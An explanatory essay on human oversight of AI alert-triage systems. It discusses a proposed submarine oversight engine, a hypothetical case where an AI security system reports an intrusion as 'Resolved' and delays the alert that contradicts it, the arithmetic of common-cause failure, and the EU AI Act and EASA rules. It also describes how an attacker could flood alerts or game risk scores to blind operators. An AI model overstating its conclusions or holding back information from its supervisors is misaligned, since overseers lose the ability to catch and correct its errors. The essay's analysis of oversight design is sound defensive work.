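*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a design of this kind for submarines. The operator is a Fire Control Technician, a sailor who runs the combat control system and would also watch a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI system flags suspicious events and writes a reasoning trace for each one, justifying its classification step by step.

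The display lists serious and trivial alerts together, so a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence, appears alongside a notice about outdated printer firmware. The crew can fix some problems at sea, but others have to wait for a depot, and some never clear. Technicians who see enough of these alerts stop believing the display. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or about three a minute. The teams could not act on 67% of them and said 83% were false.

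The proposed "oversight engine" sits between the AI system and the technician. It sets how much of each case the technician sees, based on the case's risk and how busy the crew is likely to be.

#### Load and exposure

The engine estimates load from data the submarine already records, so nobody has to wear a sensor. Load is high if a weapon is powered, someone has fallen overboard or the submarine is tracking more than 15 other vessels. It is also high at periscope depth, or if the submarine has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. A deep submarine tracking few vessels has a low load.

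Cyber exposure is a separate estimate of how likely the submarine's current outside connections are to lead to a real attack. High load is a reason to show the technician fewer minor alerts, and high exposure is a reason to show more. The two can move in opposite directions, so a combined score would hide the difference.

| Situation | Load | Exposure | Effect on alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine communications period | Low | High | More alerts reach the technician |
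| Evading a torpedo with no outside connection | High | Low | Fewer minor alerts reach the technician |
| Periscope depth with communications open | High | High | The decision depends on the alert's importance and whether outside help is available |

#### Four ways to handle a case

For each case, the engine also estimates risk from signs such as the AI system's confidence and the length of its reasoning. It then takes one of four actions: it handles the case itself and logs it, shows the technician the single riskiest step in the reasoning, shows the full reasoning, or, if the submarine can communicate, sends the case to a cyber team on shore.

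When the technician has time, the engine shows more cases in full, which gives the technician practice. When load is high, it handles more cases itself and mostly shows single steps. It also defers minor notifications, although the paper sets no deadline for delivering them.

The running example shows why such a combination is attractive. Suppose a similar system handles 20 of the operator's 40 events an hour, shows one step for 12 of them and shows the full record for 8. The times are again invented:

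12 single steps × 30 seconds + 8 full records × 2 minutes = 6 + 16 = 22 minutes, a load of 37%

The operator's load was 133% without the three strategies. But with all three in use, the operator sees only 8 of the 40 records in full and has to open the log to see 20 of the events.

#### An untested proposal

Nobody has tested the engine. Conklin and colleagues present its central claim, that conditions around the submarine predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis. They describe the load rules as candidates that need calibrating against recorded data and human performance. If conditions around the submarine predict nothing beyond what the AI system's own confidence already does, the design would offer little that is new.

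They also warn that the engine itself may make the technician complacent. If it handles more cases whenever the technician is busy, the technician may get used to approving whatever it does. They therefore require a log of every case the engine handles alone, and occasional forced reviews by a person.

Another weakness of the load estimate is that it describes the whole control room, so a trainee and a veteran on the same watch get the same figure. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the number of alerts should count towards load. Its table of rules includes a warning that an attacker could influence alert volume, but its later description of the engine lists alert volume among the inputs. If the engine used it, an attacker could send a flood of harmless alerts to make the technician look overloaded, and the engine would then show fewer minor alerts.

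The estimates of load and exposure are separate, but parts of the engine depend on the same readings, so one faulty reading can weaken two protections. For example, if the communications status wrongly shows that the submarine has no outside connection, exposure looks low and the engine is less likely to show the technician more alerts. The engine also rules out asking the shore team for help.

### An error that stays hidden for an hour

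A system that combines the three strategies can also make its own mistakes hard for the operator to notice. In a hypothetical case, a security analyst supervises an AI system that protects a company's network.

| Time | What happens | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | An intruder's program on workstation 12 contacts an outside server. The system mistakes it for a faulty updater, blocks that connection and closes the case. | Nothing yet |
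| 14:01 | The system summarises the case. | "Workstation 12: update fault. Resolved." |
| 14:20 | The workstation starts copying files from a company server. The system links this to the closed case, rates it as minor and holds the alert because the analyst is busy. | Nothing |
| 15:20 | The maximum wait runs out. | The alert, in a list of 15 |

The intruder has had an hour to copy files. The analyst has made no obvious mistake, because nothing in the summary was a reason to open the record, and the alert that contradicted the summary was not on the screen.

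The analyst would have had a better chance if the system had used only one of the strategies. If it had acted automatically but withheld nothing, the alert at 14:20 would have given the analyst reason to doubt the action within twenty minutes. If it had only summarised, the case would still have been open, and the analyst would have had to decide what to do. If it had only held alerts, the analyst would have read the full record of the first connection and might already have suspected workstation 12.

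The word "resolved" is especially harmful because it reports the system's conclusion as a fact. "Blocked one connection; cause not confirmed" is almost as short and describes what the system did. It would also help if the system kept the case open until something other than its own diagnosis, such as a scan of the workstation, confirmed that the problem was gone.

### Common-cause failure

The analyst had three cues that might have revealed the error: the result of the automatic action, the summary and the later alert. Suppose each of them reveals an error 60% of the time, and so fails 40% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

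0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%

About 94 of every 100 errors would then be discovered. But in the example, the cues failed for the same reason. The system's low risk score led it to close the case, write a reassuring summary and hold the alert. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several protections that seemed to back each other up.

The remaining protection depends on how many of the failures share a cause. In every row of this table, each cue fails for 40 of every 100 errors.

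| Cause of the failures | Errors that all three cues miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Each cue fails independently | 6 |
| Half of each cue's failures come from a shared fault | 21 |
| All of each cue's failures come from a shared fault | 40 |

In the middle row, a faulty score suppresses all three cues for 20 of the 100 errors. Each cue independently misses a quarter of the other 80, so all three miss about one more (80 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.25). In the bottom row, three cues are no better than one.

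Testing each cue separately would give 60% in all three cases, so a designer could not tell the cases apart. The test has to put known errors through the whole system and count how many reach the operator by any route. It should include errors that the system confidently rates as harmless, because these are the most likely to suppress every cue. An attacker who learned how to get a low score would produce such errors on purpose.

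### Safeguards and their cost

A safeguard against common-cause failure has to work even when the risk score is wrong. It also has to fit within the time the operator has, or it will bring back the overload the system was meant to relieve.

#### A log of everything hidden

Conklin and colleagues require the engine to keep its reasoning for every case it handles alone, so that a reviewer can later inspect the decision to hide the case. This log makes hidden errors recoverable, and investigators need it after an incident, but it does little during the shift unless somebody reads it. In the running example, the system handles 20 events an hour by itself, or 160 in an 8-hour shift. Reading all 160 entries at 2 minutes each would take more than five hours.

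The log should hold the original data as well as the system's reasoning. Conklin and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match the computation that produced its answer. If the log for workstation 12 contained only the explanation about a faulty updater, a reviewer would probably agree with it, but seeing the address of the outside server might make them suspicious. The log should also record when the system held each alert and the alert's score at the time. Otherwise, an investigator could think an event happened later than it did because the alert was delayed.

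#### Alerts that bypass holding

Some alerts can go straight to the operator whatever their score. A rule could send the analyst every new alert about a machine whose case the system closed in the past day. The analyst would then have seen the file copying at 14:20, next to a summary that described the problem as over.

A wrong diagnosis cannot switch off such a rule, because the rule needs only the machine's name and the time. The submarine engine's protection is weaker. High exposure lowers the threshold for showing an alert even when load is high, but an alert with a badly mistaken score could still fall below the lowered threshold.

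If the rule sent the operator in the running example 3 more events an hour in full, it would add 6 minutes of work and raise the load from 37% to 47%. The list of bypass rules has to stay short, though. People will want to add a rule after every serious incident, and after a few years most alerts might bypass holding. A fixed rule also covers only situations that somebody anticipated.

#### Separate models for acting and reporting

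A designer can have one model act and another report on the result. The reporting model should work from the original data. If it gets only the first model's account, such as "update fault", it will probably reword that account without adding information.

Two models can still share a fault, because they may have learned from similar data or depend on the same faulty sensor. Using separate models also doesn't help if both receive the same risk score. Separating them might move a system from the bottom row of the table above to the middle row, which would cut unnoticed errors from 40 to 21 in 100, but it is unlikely to move the system to the top row.

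The models will sometimes disagree even when the first was right, and the operator has to resolve it. If this happened in 2 of the 40 events an hour and took 2 minutes each time, it would add another 4 minutes of work each hour.

#### Random forced review

Random review is the only one of these safeguards that can find errors without anyone knowing in advance what they look like. The selection has to be random because if the system picked the cases with the highest risk scores, it would leave out the errors it had wrongly scored as safe.

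The sample needs to be fairly large. If 2% of the cases are wrong, the chance that a randomly chosen case is right is 98%, and the chance that a sample contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of cases in the sample

For a 95% chance of including an error, n has to be 149. With 50 cases, the chance is only about 64%.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises an error when it appears. A reviewer who recognises only 60% of errors needs 249 cases for the same chance of finding one. If the system improves so that only 0.2% of cases are wrong, even a perfect reviewer needs nearly 1,500. Finding one error shows that the system makes errors, but most of the others remain undetected in the log.

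Reviewing 149 cases at 2 minutes each takes almost five hours. Spread over five shifts, that is about 30 cases and an hour of work per shift, or 7.5 minutes in every hour. The load in the running example would rise from 37% to 49%, which is still comfortable. Adding the bypass rule and the disagreements between models would bring it to 66%, just under the 70% rule of thumb. The operator started with 22 minutes of work per hour and the rule allows 42, so the safeguards together would use well over half of the 20 minutes available.

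Conklin and colleagues want forced reviews to keep the technician in practice as well as to find errors, but they don't specify how many to do or when. A good arrangement is to choose cases at random from the whole shift and review them when load is low. Reviewing during an emergency would be dangerous, and sampling only cases from quiet periods would be a mistake because the engine handles most cases alone when the technician is busy. A colleague who wasn't on that shift could do some of the reviews to spare the technician, but the technician would then lose that practice.

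### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, designers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, which supplies the system, can build measures into it or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

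The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe stop

An additional rule for certain systems that identify people from biometric data requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

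These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Annex III covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026 and that not every AI system in those areas counts as high-risk. A power company therefore cannot assume that its alarm assistant falls under Article 14 just because electricity is critical infrastructure.

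The AI Act's requirement that providers enable awareness of automation bias may achieve less than it seems to. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines this requirement and describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. Awareness alone is also a weak remedy, since many participants in the complacency experiments missed failures despite a warning that the automation was imperfect. Providers can explain the bias in training, but deployers decide how many cases an operator must supervise per hour.

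How inspectors will test compliance also matters. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the analyst's system has a log, a stop button and a training course, but only an experiment with known errors would reveal that a wrong score can suppress all three cues.

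### What European aviation guidance asks for

In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes cooperation, in which the AI system follows a fixed division of tasks, from collaboration, in which the person and the system can change that division as they work. The paper is early guidance that applicants can use while formal rules are being prepared.

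Several of EASA's objectives directly concern the three strategies. The system should give feedback on automatic actions early enough for the person to double-check or veto them. If an action affects how the crew conducts the flight, the system should tell them beforehand. EASA's example is a system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear, which changes how the aircraft performs.

With on-demand detail, people should be able to get an explanation, or more of one, when they ask. The amount of detail should depend on the situation, the person's expertise and their trust in the system. EASA expects short explanations when time is critical, and suggests that people who trust the system may accept less detail. Designers should be careful about giving trusting users less detail, because people who trust the system too much need evidence of its mistakes, and shorter explanations would show them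 less of it.

When a system delays information, it should still report unsafe operating conditions in time for the person to correct them. Collaborative systems should also support shared situation awareness, so that the person and the system work from the same understanding of events. Under the guidance, the system should provide information that suits the phase of operation, the person's tasks and their requests, since people don't need all the available data.

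In September, EASA (2026) told aviation authorities in the Asia-Pacific region that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The submarine engine's designers would need a good answer, since the engine gives the technician the least information when the submarine is in the most difficulty.

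Binding aviation rules are still being developed. Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law and, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), applies from 27 July 2026. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications to apply the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses by September. It also reports that a second proposal will adapt the specifications to individual areas of aviation.

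### The gap around withheld information

Neither Article 14 nor the 2024 guidance settles when a system may keep relevant information from the person supervising it. Article 14 sets no maximum delay for an alert and doesn't require the system to show that it is holding one. A regulator might infer such limits from the duty to let people detect anomalies, but providers can't yet be sure of that. EASA's wording about "timely" information and relevance to the person's tasks comes closer to settling the question. However, the system often has to decide what is relevant, and that decision was the error in the workstation 12 case.

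The right to request more detail doesn't close this gap, because people can ask only about things they know exist. At 14:30, the analyst could have stopped the system, overridden its decision or demanded a full explanation of the closed case, but their screen showed only a line reading "Resolved".
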